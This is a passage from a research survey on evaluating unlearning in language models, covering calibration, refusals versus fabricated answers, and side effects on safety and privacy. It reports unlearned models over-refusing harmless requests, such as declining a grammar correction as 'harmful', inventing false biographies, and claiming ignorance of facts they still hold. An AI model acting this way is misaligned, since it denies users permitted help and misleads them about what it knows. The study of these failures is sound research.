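| Original | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 50% on the rest (25 right) | 70% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 99% on every question | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Uniform | 70% on every question | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

The third model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence no longer tells a user which answers to check.

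A multiple-choice score would miss both changes. In the earlier example with four answer letters, the right letter had 83 per cent of the probability among them. Doubling the gaps between the letters' logits raises that share to 98 per cent and halving them lowers it to 58 per cent, but the right letter still ranks first.

Accuracy can also hide what a model does when it lacks an answer:

| Behaviour on 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions |
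|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained topic, always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Retained topic, declines when unsure | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 86% |
| Forgotten topic, invents | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Forgotten topic, declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | none answered |

### Four replies that all counted as success

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, list four replies that an unlearned model might give when someone asks how to ruin a neighbour's lawn:

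| Type | Reply |
|---|---|
| Blank | Nothing, or only spaces |
| Random | Stray words and symbols |
| Irrelevant | "Sky is blue, grass is green" |
| Refusal | A statement that it can't help, with a reason |

Earlier tests of unlearning for safety counted all four as successes. Zhao and colleagues count only the refusal, because they consider the other three irresponsible from an assistant that should be honest, and unpleasant for users. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on the harmful prompts used for unlearning from 67.4 to 95.5 per cent, while RMU left it almost unchanged, at 67.2 per cent.

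The list has no separate category for answers that are fluent, relevant and false. Such answers matter most when the target is a fact about a person, because a reader can easily recognize a blank or a string of symbols as a failure but may believe a false biography.

### What the model should say instead

One option is to train the model to give a fixed refusal. Singh and colleagues chose "No idea" as JensUn's target response because they did not want to replace a fact with a possible hallucination. Gu, Du and colleagues (*Unlearners Can Lie*, 2026) argue that an honest unlearned model should admit that it lacks the knowledge and stand by that admission when the user asks again. They consider a made-up substitute more misleading than admitting uncertainty.

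If the model still has the knowledge, though, "I don't know" is a false answer. If it refuses only for certain people, a questioner can infer that someone probably had information about those people removed. The model can also start refusing questions about people it should still discuss.

The second option is to make the model behave as if it had never seen the data. This fits a privacy request's aim of undoing the data's influence, and it needn't reveal that anyone made a request. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts false answers because a model trained without the data may also hallucinate. It suggests that the earlier fine-tuning, rather than unlearning, may cause them.

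Yuan and colleagues object that nobody can predict what such a model would output. TOFU offers an approximation, a model fine-tuned only on the authors whose data should be kept. When Yuan and colleagues tested this model with questions about the authors left out, GPT-4o classified 74 per cent of its answers as hallucinations. One author's father was a civil engineer and her mother was unemployed, but the model gave their jobs as makeup artist and research scientist. People might believe and repeat such claims, and the person concerned might have to publish the truth to correct them, which would defeat the purpose of the unlearning request.

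The 74 per cent may not apply to ordinary chat models, because TOFU's fine-tuning trains a model to answer every question about an invented author. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), by contrast, expects a well-trained chat model to refuse when asked about a fact it was not trained on. It defines successful unlearning as matching the uncertainty of a model trained without the fact. The first two options therefore lead to the same output only if the model already declines to answer when it lacks the fact.

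On a third view, any output that omits the fact is acceptable. This requirement is the easiest to state and covers the main concern when the knowledge is secret or dangerous. Li, Wang and colleagues come close to this view. They want replies to be fluent and logical, whatever their meaning, and clearly different from the original model's. But the false biography would also meet this standard, and so can unsafe answers. An RMU model gave Gu and colleagues a fabricated description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks.

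For a public chatbot, refusal is the easiest response to justify because it is the only one that reliably warns the user. But it is poor evidence of forgetting, so a developer who chooses it needs a separate test of whether the knowledge is gone.

### A score of 3 per cent

Doshi and Stickland published figures in 2024 that show why a low score is not enough. They reported each model's overall accuracy, which evidently counts missing answers as wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it answered. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of questions answered, which the table shows for WMDP's biology questions.

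| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions | Implied share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.710 | 0.710 | 100% |
| Llama, LLMU | 0.030 | 0.594 | 5% |
| Llama, LLMU, asked in Hindi | 0.374 | 0.486 | 77% |
| Llama, RMU | 0.108 | 0.296 | 36% |
| Zephyr, original | 0.663 | 0.665 | almost 100% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 0.185 | 0.689 | 27% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 0.146 | 0.391 | 37% |

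The Llama model unlearned with LLMU answered about 64 of the 1,273 questions and got about 38 right. Guessing on those 64 would have got about 16 right. Its score of 3 per cent therefore reflects unanswered questions rather than ignorance. Some of the missing answers may have been gibberish, since Doshi and Stickland describe unlearned models answering harmful queries with nonsense.

The accuracy of 59 per cent on answered questions doesn't by itself show that the model knew the other answers, because it may have answered only the questions it found easiest. The Hindi version gives better evidence, because the model got 37 per cent of all the questions right, while guessing on the 77 per cent it answered would have given about 19 per cent. After further training on ordinary web pages, its accuracy in English rose to 72.7 per cent, slightly above the original model's. RMU's results look more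 like ignorance, at least on Llama, where accuracy on answered questions was close to guessing.

A score far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing should worry an evaluator. A model that scores 3 per cent must either leave most questions unanswered or avoid the right option, and it can only avoid the right option if it retains some of the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland's 20 per cent cutoff for choosing checkpoints favoured models with this fault.

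### Invention and excessive ignorance

Yuan and colleagues found different problems in untargeted methods, which don't specify what the model should answer instead, and targeted ones, which train it to refuse. After NPO on TOFU, one model invented the name Fatima Al-Sabah for an author it had been trained to forget. Another NPO model said that an author it should have remembered had written five novels instead of nine, and it repeated some titles when listing them.

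Targeted methods made models claim ignorance too often. In a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people and then asked it about 20 others who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Every method in the table except IDK+AP also used ordinary training on the retain set. TriviaQA consists of short general-knowledge questions with written answers.

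| Method | Utility on other people | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| IDK | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

IDK lowered MMLU by little more than a point, but utility on people the model was not meant to forget fell to zero. That utility score is a harmonic mean, so a single component near zero can pull the whole score down to about zero. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the model treating these people almost the same as those it was meant to forget, and refusing questions about either group.

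The usual retain loss doesn't prevent this because it trains the model to give the right answer but doesn't directly train it not to refuse. Suppose the model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.9, and unlearning lowers only the first token's probability, to 0.1, because "I" has become more likely. The average token probability is still 0.86, but the model now begins with "I don't know" and never reaches the other 19 tokens.

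The answer preservation loss, the "AP" in IDK+AP, compares the refusal $y'$ with the right answer $y$ on each retained question:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

It makes the refusal less likely and the answer more likely, with a stronger effect as the refusal's likelihood approaches the answer's. This restored most of the utility on questions about other people, though performance on TriviaQA stayed well below its original level.

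For untargeted unlearning, Yuan and colleagues proposed maximizing entropy by training the model toward equal probabilities for every possible next token on forget text, so that it favours no false answer. This preserved TriviaQA performance far better than NPO did. But uncertainty about each token doesn't make a model express uncertainty in its answers. When Gu and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr, the model refused only 3.6 per cent of forget-set questions.

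Later work has tried to train the model to refuse. In *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), Tan and others found that strong unlearning harms utility, while cautious unlearning leads the model to fabricate new answers in place of the removed ones. They added a safe reply such as "I'm not sure" to the training objective.

### Refusals without ignorance

Gu and colleagues found that forgetting and refusal often don't occur together. RMU removed most of Zephyr's measured biology knowledge, but the model refused only 1.4 per cent of written forget-set questions, compared with 1.9 per cent before unlearning. Their automatic detector wrongly flags about 2.3 per cent of replies that aren't refusals, so neither figure is clearly different from zero.

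IDK+AP had the reverse problem on a second model, with 8 billion parameters. Refusals rose from 5.9 to 15.0 per cent, while accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent. The model had learned to refuse some questions that it could still answer correctly from a list of options.

Gu and colleagues also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. After NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose it 71.0 per cent of the time, but because NPO had taught it to prefer the last position, not to abstain. When they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model chose that 71.1 per cent of the time. In another test they shuffled the position of the added option, and the model chose "I don't know" 19 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18 per cent, both close to the 20 per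 cent expected from guessing.

Their own method, ReVa, starts with a model unlearned with RMU. They ask it 20 questions that nobody could answer and average its internal activations just before it replies. They then train the model to move its activations on forget text toward this average. The table compares ReVa with ordinary refusal training after RMU, both on Zephyr.

| Method | Refused at first | Refused and stood by it |
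|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

The second column comes from asking the model whether it is really sure it doesn't know, with instructions to reply only "Yes" or "No". This measures whether the model maintains its claim under mild pressure, not whether it can supply the fact. In a longer test, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 25 per cent in the fifth.

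ReVa also needs RMU to remove the knowledge first. Applied directly to the original model, it left WMDP accuracy unchanged at 64.7 per cent and refusals at 2.4 per cent.

### Confidence before and after unlearning

Gu and colleagues found that models became more certain of their answers to forgotten biology questions after gradient ascent and NPO, when losing the facts should have made them less certain. The entropy of the first token fell sharply, meaning that the models put most of their probability on very few tokens. Many of those tokens were rare or irrelevant.

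Gradient ascent can also make a model less certain. Hager and colleagues stopped it early to get this effect, and found that methods tied closely to the original model changed uncertainty only modestly. A single run can make a model less certain and then more certain again. If unlearning moves probability from the right token to one junk token, entropy rises from near 0 to 1 bit when the two are equally likely, then falls back toward 0 as the junk token becomes more likely.

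In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in forgotten facts and the facts that support them. They turned each fact into a question with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They divided the logits by a constant (temperature scaling) to bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, then computed the entropy over the three options, which can range from 0 to 1.58 bits.

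In one example, the model had to forget that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto.

| Fact | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| B+H Architects created Brookfield Place | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |

The model became unsure of the forgotten fact, but a second model could still infer it from two supporting facts. The original model also became less confident in those two facts. Its chance of answering "Yes" fell from about 98 to 89 per cent for one and from 99 to 91 per cent for the other, assuming the rest of the probability went to a single other option. This is only one example, so it can't show how common the effect is.

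Wei and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 nearby facts that didn't support the forgotten ones, to see whether their answers changed after unlearning. After gradient ascent on facts in question form, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept only 26 per cent of its answers, even at the best of ten stages of training. Its MMLU score was 0.633 before and after. When the training used plain sentences instead, the model kept 95 per cent of its answers, though it also forgot much less. The answer to every training question was "Yes", so the model may simply have learned to avoid that word.

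The consistency score counts a switch to "No" the same as a switch to "Unknown". If the fact is true, "No" is a false denial and "Unknown" is an abstention, so reporting the two counts separately would give more information about the damage.

Few studies measure a language model's ECE or Brier score before and after unlearning. Wei and colleagues used ECE to check their confidence estimates. Hager and colleagues' scores are for a small classifier run on the original model's activations. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that ECE fell from 0.144 to 0.062 on Qwen3.5-27B, but this was due to temperature scaling, not unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* compares the prediction loss on correct answers before and after unlearning, which shows how likely the model is to give the right answer but not whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

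Some limits follow from other results, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \bigl|\,\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{acc}\,\bigr|$$

If a model puts nearly all its probability on a junk token, its confidence is close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0, so its expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole vocabulary must be close to 1. The same model could look almost perfectly calibrated if confidence is computed over the answer letters alone. Fan and colleagues found that NPO made the four letters' logits nearly identical on WMDP questions, so confidence among the letters would be about 25 per cent, and accuracy was 28 per cent. An evaluator who reports ECE therefore has to state which tokens the confidence covers.

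The closest evidence on retained topics comes from Gu and colleagues, who asked models everyday questions and then asked them whether their own answers were reasonable. Zephyr answered yes 87.9 per cent of the time before unlearning and 89.6 per cent after RMU. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate was 86.2 per cent before unlearning, 95.2 per cent after IDK+AP and 6.4 per cent after NPO. A model that always answered yes would score 100 per cent, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. Checking whether the approved answers were correct would show whether the IDK+AP model had become more accurate or only more confident.

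## Over-refusal and weakened safety behaviour

A model abstains when it lacks an answer. Chat models also refuse some requests they could answer, because developers train them not to help with things like weapons or fraud. Unlearning can disturb that training, and the model may then start refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) or stop refusing harmful ones.

MMLU detects neither over-refusal nor weakened safety behaviour. A model can rank the answer letters correctly even if it would respond to every question with a written refusal. The benchmark contains no harmful requests, so a model that had stopped refusing them could score as well as before.

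The refusal rate on harmful prompts is incomplete too, since a model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent. A better check is the gap between two rates:

$$G = R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $R$ is the share of prompts of that kind that the model refuses. The gap is zero if the model refuses every prompt or refuses none.

### Seven methods on Llama-2-Chat

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, MUBENCH, to measure how often a model responds safely to harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones, alongside its utility. They did not count blank or random replies as safe. The benchmark combines 18 datasets: four of harmful prompts, two of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 12 utility tests. They also attacked each model with ten kinds of jailbreak.

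The study applied seven unlearning methods to three open chat models. The aim was to remove harmful replies rather than a body of knowledge, so the forget set held 1,400 harmful examples and the retain set was TruthfulQA. Gradient ascent (GA) and NPO each had a KL penalty on the retain set. "GA + Mismatch" also trained the model to give unrelated replies to harmful prompts. Task Vector, Ethos and SKU fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful data, then subtract some or all of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

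One of the harmless sets, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft. The other, OKTest, has 300 safe questions containing words associated with harm. Three people read the replies and counted only full refusals. The table gives the results for Llama-2-Chat-7B, with the refusal rate on harmful prompts averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Successful jailbreaks (%) | XSTest refused (%) | OKTest refused (%) | Utility average | MT-Bench |
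|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2 | 53.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 51.3 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.7 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 56.3 | 47.9 | 2.65 |
| GA + Mismatch | 94.5 | 12.5 | 99.7 | 53.0 | 48.2 | 3.55 |
| NPO | 93.5 | 39.3 | 54.8 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 4.07 |
| RMU | 72.6 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 51.2 | 5.06 |
| Task Vector | 93.0 | 25.6 | 46.0 | 43.0 | 51.4 | 4.17 |
| Ethos | 95.6 | 22.1 | 57.2 | 25.0 | 44.5 | 4.27 |
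| SKU | 70.7 | 52.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 5.25 |

Gradient ascent made the model refuse nearly all harmful prompts, but it also raised the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 8 to 98.7 per cent, slightly above the rate on harmful ones. The harmful-prompt rate minus the safe-prompt rate fell from 64 percentage points to −2. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because an automatic classifier judged the replies to harmful prompts and also counted disclaimers and balanced statements as refusals. That difference can't explain the rise on safe prompts, where people judged the replies both before and after gradient ascent.

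After gradient ascent, the utility average, which excludes MT-Bench, fell by only 3.3 points. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 4.96 to 2.65 on a scale that starts at 1, losing more than half of its margin above the lowest grade. Zhao and colleagues think the other tests held up because most of them are simple multiple-choice questions. MMLU is one of these, but the average doesn't show how much its score changed. The average also includes three tests that normally require written answers (BBH, GSM8K and MATH), and a drop of about 12 points on each could account for the whole fall.

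Zhao and colleagues attribute the low MT-Bench score mainly to over-refusal. In one task, the user asked for grammar corrections to a muddled paragraph about a lost purse. The gradient ascent model declined, saying that the paragraph contained "harmful language and assumptions". The refusal was in fluent English, so it would pass tests for fluency and repetition.

RMU and SKU caused almost no over-refusal, but they didn't improve safety either. Zhao and colleagues blame the extra losses that these methods use to preserve other behaviour. RMU changed the model so little here that we can't tell from its good scores whether a stronger setting would also avoid side effects.

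### Refusals that no one trained

Gradient ascent surprisingly taught the model to refuse, even though the harmful examples in the forget set contained no refusals. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a refusal region, a part of the model's internal space that earlier safety training had linked with refusing.

To look for the region, they recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each prompt and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation. In the original Llama-2-Chat, the harmful prompts the model refused formed a separate cluster from those it answered. Gradient ascent moved both the harmful prompts and the harmless XSTest prompts toward the refusal cluster. RMU left both kinds of prompt where they were.

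The squeezing effect described earlier could explain the shift, since a refusal is probably among the most likely alternatives to a harmful reply in a model with thorough safety training. The model would then also refuse more harmless prompts that sound harmful, because it represents them similarly to harmful ones and the retain set contains few examples of them to prevent the change.

A plot of two directions can't establish that the shift causes the refusals, but an experiment by Dang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They used a refusal vector to steer the forget text toward refusal, and their model then refused harmless instructions too. A random vector had almost no such effect.

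The effect of gradient ascent also depends on a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues used it to try to make two versions of Zephyr-7B safer. Both were built on the same base model, but one was trained only on example answers and the other also on preferences between answers. Gradient ascent lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks from 74.2 to 60.6 per cent on the preference-trained version, but raised it from 77.0 to 84.9 per cent on the other.

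### Mistral and Vicuna

Zhao and colleagues ran the same seven methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, which were trained on example answers but not on preferences. In the table, the first number in each refusal column is for harmful prompts and the second is for XSTest. The other columns give the utility average and then MT-Bench.

| Method | Mistral, refused (%) | Mistral, utility | Vicuna, refused (%) | Vicuna, utility |
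|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.3 / 0.0 | 55.6 / 5.64 | 32.2 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 5.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.7 / 1.2 | 54.2 / 5.84 | 45.0 / 0.4 | 48.7 / 4.73 |
| GA + Mismatch | 58.2 / 6.4 | 52.9 / 5.64 | 44.7 / 0.4 | 49.2 / 5.20 |
| NPO | 84.5 / 11.6 | 50.7 / 5.49 | 76.7 / 8.8 | 52.7 / 5.06 |
| RMU | 25.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 5.44 | 32.6 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 5.08 |
| Task Vector | 28.2 / 0.4 | 53.6 / 5.79 | 39.6 / 6.8 | 51.7 / 4.89 |
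| Ethos | 81.8 / 3.6 | 49.5 / 4.96 | 90.6 / 34.8 | 43.9 / 4.21 |
| SKU | 26.1 / 0.4 | 55.3 / 5.52 | 30.7 / 0.0 | 51.8 / 4.94 |

Gradient ascent, which had drastic effects on Llama, caused hardly any over-refusal on these models and improved their safety much less. Zhao and colleagues found no distinct refusal cluster in either model and attribute the weaker effects to its absence. But NPO and Ethos sharply increased refusals of harmful prompts on both models, so a distinct cluster can't be necessary for such an increase.

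Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning faces a trilemma, in which better safety comes with more over-refusal and lower utility. NPO did better than that suggests. It widened the refusal gap from 25 to 73 points on Mistral and from 32 to 68 on Vicuna, so both models became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from safe ones. This improvement was mostly limited to plain requests, since jailbreaks still succeeded 75.7 per cent of the time on Mistral and 85.7 per cent on Vicuna.

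NPO on Mistral also reverses the usual pattern. The utility average fell by almost five points, but the score on MT-Bench, a chat test, fell by only 0.15, so an evaluator who ran only MT-Bench would have missed the loss in utility.

Refusal rates miss some bad answers to harmless prompts, because any direct attempt to answer counts as compliance, even if it is wrong or irrelevant. For example, one XSTest prompt is about where to find a murder (flock) of crows. After unlearning with Ethos, Llama replied that there is no such thing. After unlearning with Task Vector, Vicuna produced "crow2: crow3: crow4:" and so on. Both unhelpful replies would count as compliance.

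### Over-refusal near forgotten facts

MUBENCH's methods were meant to change how models respond to harmful prompts, so some increase in refusals was intended. Singh and colleagues tested ordinary facts with JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions it is meant to forget. They asked 400 questions closely related to the five forgotten historical events, each in ten wordings.

None of the 4,000 replies contained the exact phrase "No idea", and only 3.4 per cent resembled a refusal. About 88 per cent of the questions drew no refusal in any wording. The other 12 per cent, about 47 questions, drew a refusal in at least one wording, so a user might get an answer after rephrasing.

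The average combines topics with different rates. Refusals and looping refusal words together made up 0.5 per cent of replies about space missions but 9.0 per cent of those about topics near the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The model had also trained on the answers to these 400 questions. It could do worse on neighbouring questions it hadn't seen, as did the refusal-trained models that claimed ignorance of people they should have remembered.

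### When refusals on one topic are removed

Developers sometimes want fewer refusals. A medical chatbot, for instance, has to discuss subjects that a general assistant might avoid. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to remove refusals on one topic and checked whether refusals on six others remained.

The table shows refusal rates when the topic was public safety. "Repaired" refers to models also trained on retained refusals from the other topics and on some harmless requests.

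| Topic | Mistral: before, after, repaired (%) | Qwen: before, after, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety (the target) | 94.0, 36.6, 40.9 | 98.0, 18.3, 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0, 10.0, 69.5 | 93.0, 13.0, 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5, 39.5, 56.5 | 100, 62.0, 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100, 96.5, 94.0 | 100, 71.0, 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8, 16.7, 26.0 | 41.7, 33.3, 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0, 9.5, 18.0 | 32.0, 25.0, 25.0 |
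| Sensitive content | 22.8, 16.7, 33.3 | 35.0, 7.0, 12.3 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1, 58.0, 58.2 | 71.7, 71.5, 70.2 |

On Mistral, refusals of prompts about bias fell by 57 points, almost exactly as much as refusals on the target topic, while MMLU fell by about one point. On Qwen, cybersecurity refusals fell by 80 points and MMLU by 0.2.

The MMLU scores stayed steady partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose checkpoints whose score on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3 per cent. A developer using the same rule to approve releases would have approved both models.

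The spill-over was smaller when cybersecurity was the unlearning target. Mistral's refusal rate on public safety fell from 94 to 64 per cent, but its rate on bias fell by only two points. Qwen's refusal rate fell by seven points on public safety and ten on sensitive content.

Removing refusals on public safety had a beneficial side effect, as it also reduced over-refusal. Qwen's over-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 51.5 to 10.5 per cent and Mistral's from 42.0 to 34.5 per cent. These starting rates are much higher than the zero that Zhao and colleagues found for an earlier Mistral model, so the two measurements aren't comparable.

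Adding retained refusals helped, but unevenly. Mistral regained all of its cybersecurity refusals but less than a third of the bias refusals it had lost. Qwen's privacy refusals didn't recover.

Mushtaq and colleagues link the spill-over to overlap between topics inside the original model. In one of Mistral's early layers, the direction representing cybersecurity was most similar to activations on public safety prompts, while the public safety direction overlapped with every other topic. Refusals broadly fell for the topics the overlap suggested, so measuring it could help developers choose which topics to test first. But the comparison covers only two target topics, and toxicity refusals on Mistral barely changed despite the overlap.

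Mushtaq and colleagues found that refusals on different topics are connected and that MMLU scores don't reflect the loss of refusals. But they set out to remove refusals, so their results don't show that unlearning a novel, a person or virology makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Tests of released unlearned models

*From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on that question by testing models that other researchers unlearned for ordinary reasons and then released. Its framework, CrossRiskEval, measures how a change aimed at one of three risks (safety, fairness or privacy) affects the other two.

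Four of their models started from a Llama-2-Chat model fine-tuned on news articles and then unlearned copyrighted text. Meng and colleagues compared each with the model before unlearning, generated five replies per prompt, and reported the relative change:

$$\text{Change} = \frac{\left|\text{after} - \text{before}\right|}{\text{before}} \times 100\%$$

In the table, a plus sign means more risk and a minus sign less. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

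| Risk | Gradient ascent | GA with KL | GradDiff | IDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | −0.5%* | +1.6%* | +2.4%* | +8.0%* |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | −3.8% | +65.7%* | +100%* | +41.9%* |
| Toxicity after a successful jailbreak | +21.1% | +33.6% | +27.9% | −23.3% |
| Agreement with stereotypes | −0.8%* | +11.6%* | +11.5%* | +14.2%* |
| Recognition of stereotypes | +21.2% | +6.1% | +45.4%* | −46.8%* |
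| Answers to biased questions | +0.2% | +2.5%* | +1.7% | +10.3%* |

Of these 24 changes, 12 are significant increases in risk, three are significant decreases and nine aren't significant. Three of the four models both refused more harmless prompts and resisted misuse less. Ordinary unlearning can therefore weaken safety behaviour, though the increases in misuse were small. None of the changes in toxicity was significant.

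Gradient ascent alone had almost no effect on either kind of refusal, unlike in MUBENCH. Differences in training probably explain this. Here it removed news text instead of harmful replies, and it appears to have had the lowest learning rate of the four, judging by the names of the released files.

The relative changes make the size of the damage hard to judge. A 100 per cent increase in over-refusal could mean a rise from 2 to 4 per cent or from 30 to 60. Each method also has only one released model, so the significance tests can't account for differences between unlearning runs.

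It is also unclear whether unlearning improved or worsened stereotype recognition. Meng and colleagues mark GradDiff's change as an increase in risk in their table but describe it as better recognition in their text. Their table and text also conflict on the IDK result, so neither figure is good evidence of harm or improvement.

*SoSBench* (2025) reports a clearer safety improvement. The benchmark contains 3,000 requests for hazardous help in six scientific fields and measures the share of replies that violate a usage policy. RMU lowered that share on Zephyr and Mixtral, though it may also have worsened performance on science-heavy tasks. A model will also produce fewer violations if it has lost the knowledge or writes gibberish, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean more refusals.

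### Privacy, bias and truthfulness

Meng and colleagues also tested three models that had unlearned hazardous material. One was the released Zephyr model from which RMU had removed WMDP knowledge. The other two, based on Vicuna and Mistral, had unlearned harmful replies through a method called Safe Unlearning. Every change in this table is significant except those given as zero.

| Risk | Zephyr, RMU | Vicuna, Safe Unlearning | Mistral, Safe Unlearning |
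|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to privacy-sensitive questions | −36.8% | −6.7% | +6.2% |
| Misjudged privacy scenarios | +19.7% | +46.7% | +100% |
| Disclosure of memorized email addresses | +27.3% | +9.8% | +51.9% |
| Agreement with stereotypes | +3.6% | +12.8% | +35.2% |
| Recognition of stereotypes | +1.0% | +56.7% | +100% |
| Answers to biased questions | +1.1% | 0% | 0% |

Zephyr became less likely to answer direct questions about private matters but more likely to disclose email addresses when the prompt led it to complete them. Meng and colleagues say that such defences may hide a risk without removing it. A test that used only direct questions would have shown an improvement in privacy.

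The disclosure figure may rest on few cases. A change from 11 disclosures to 14 would be an increase of 27.3 per cent, and so would a change from 110 to 140. RMU's effects on bias were statistically significant but all close to zero.

Mistral's recognition risk increased by 100 per cent. If the score is accuracy, as the definitions suggest, Mistral's accuracy must have fallen to zero, which is worse than choosing options at random. The model may have refused to answer or used a format that the scoring program didn't recognize, so the increase may not mean that it became more prejudiced.

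Meng and colleagues trace these side effects to neurons that influence two risks in opposite directions. They estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a risky reply. In a Mistral model, about 458 neurons had a notably large effect on fairness risk, and 26 of those had the opposite effect on privacy risk. For four of the five safety defences they tested, most of these conflicting neurons shifted in the direction that matched the measured change in risk. Four or more matches out of five would happen by chance about 19 per cent of the time. They suggest protecting such neurons during training but haven't tested whether this prevents the side effects.

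One common form of unlearning barely changed truthfulness. When Dang and colleagues steered a model's representations of the text to be forgotten toward a random vector, accuracy on single-answer TruthfulQA questions fell from 39.0 to 38.4 per cent for Zephyr and rose from 28.2 to 28.6 per cent for Mistral-7B. When they used a vector representing truthfulness instead, accuracy rose to 44.9 per cent for Zephyr and 34.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark, because they built the vector from TruthfulQA questions.

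Removing the truthfulness direction from the forget text had the opposite effect, lowering Zephyr's TruthfulQA score to 26.1 per cent, 19 points below that of the model that had become more truthful. Their MMLU scores, 52.0 and 54.9 respectively, differed by only about three points.

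## What a loss should be measured against

Most unlearning studies measure a loss as the drop from the original model's score. That comparison suits users whose original model has been replaced by the unlearned one. It doesn't show whether the unlearning method caused the drop, because part of it may come from the request itself and part from the ordinary training that accompanies the method.

### Three reference points

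An evaluator can compare an unlearned model with any of these:

- the original model, as it was just before unlearning
- a retrained model, trained from scratch on everything except the forget set
- a control model, which starts from the original and trains on the retain set for the same number of steps, without the forget loss

Suppose a company trained a chatbot on worked maths solutions it had no right to use and now has to remove them. The scores in this example are invented.

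| Skill | Original | Retrained | Control | Unlearned | Loss against original | Loss against retrained | Loss against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80 | 70 | 81 | 68 | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| Following instructions | 75 | 75 | 66 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| History | 70 | 70 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Most of the drop in maths comes from forgetting the solutions, since a model that never saw them would score only 70. The drop in instruction following comes almost entirely from training on the retain set, so a gentler forget loss would barely help. The drop in history is damage from the forget loss.

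For any skill, the drop from the original splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{unlearned}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{retrained}})}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{retrained}} - U_{\text{unlearned}})}_{\text{collateral}}$$

In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) defend the retrained model as the reference. They give the example of a model trained on unauthorized maths solutions. If the solutions taught it to reason better in general, they argue, a model that keeps the improvement is still influenced by the data. An unlearned model that scored 79 on maths would therefore fail this test, even though users would be pleased with it.

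A control trained on the retain loss alone matters only for some retain losses. Ordinary training on retain-set answers keeps changing the model even without a forget loss. A penalty on changes to the model's outputs or activations is already at its minimum when training starts, so training on that penalty alone leaves the control identical to the original model.

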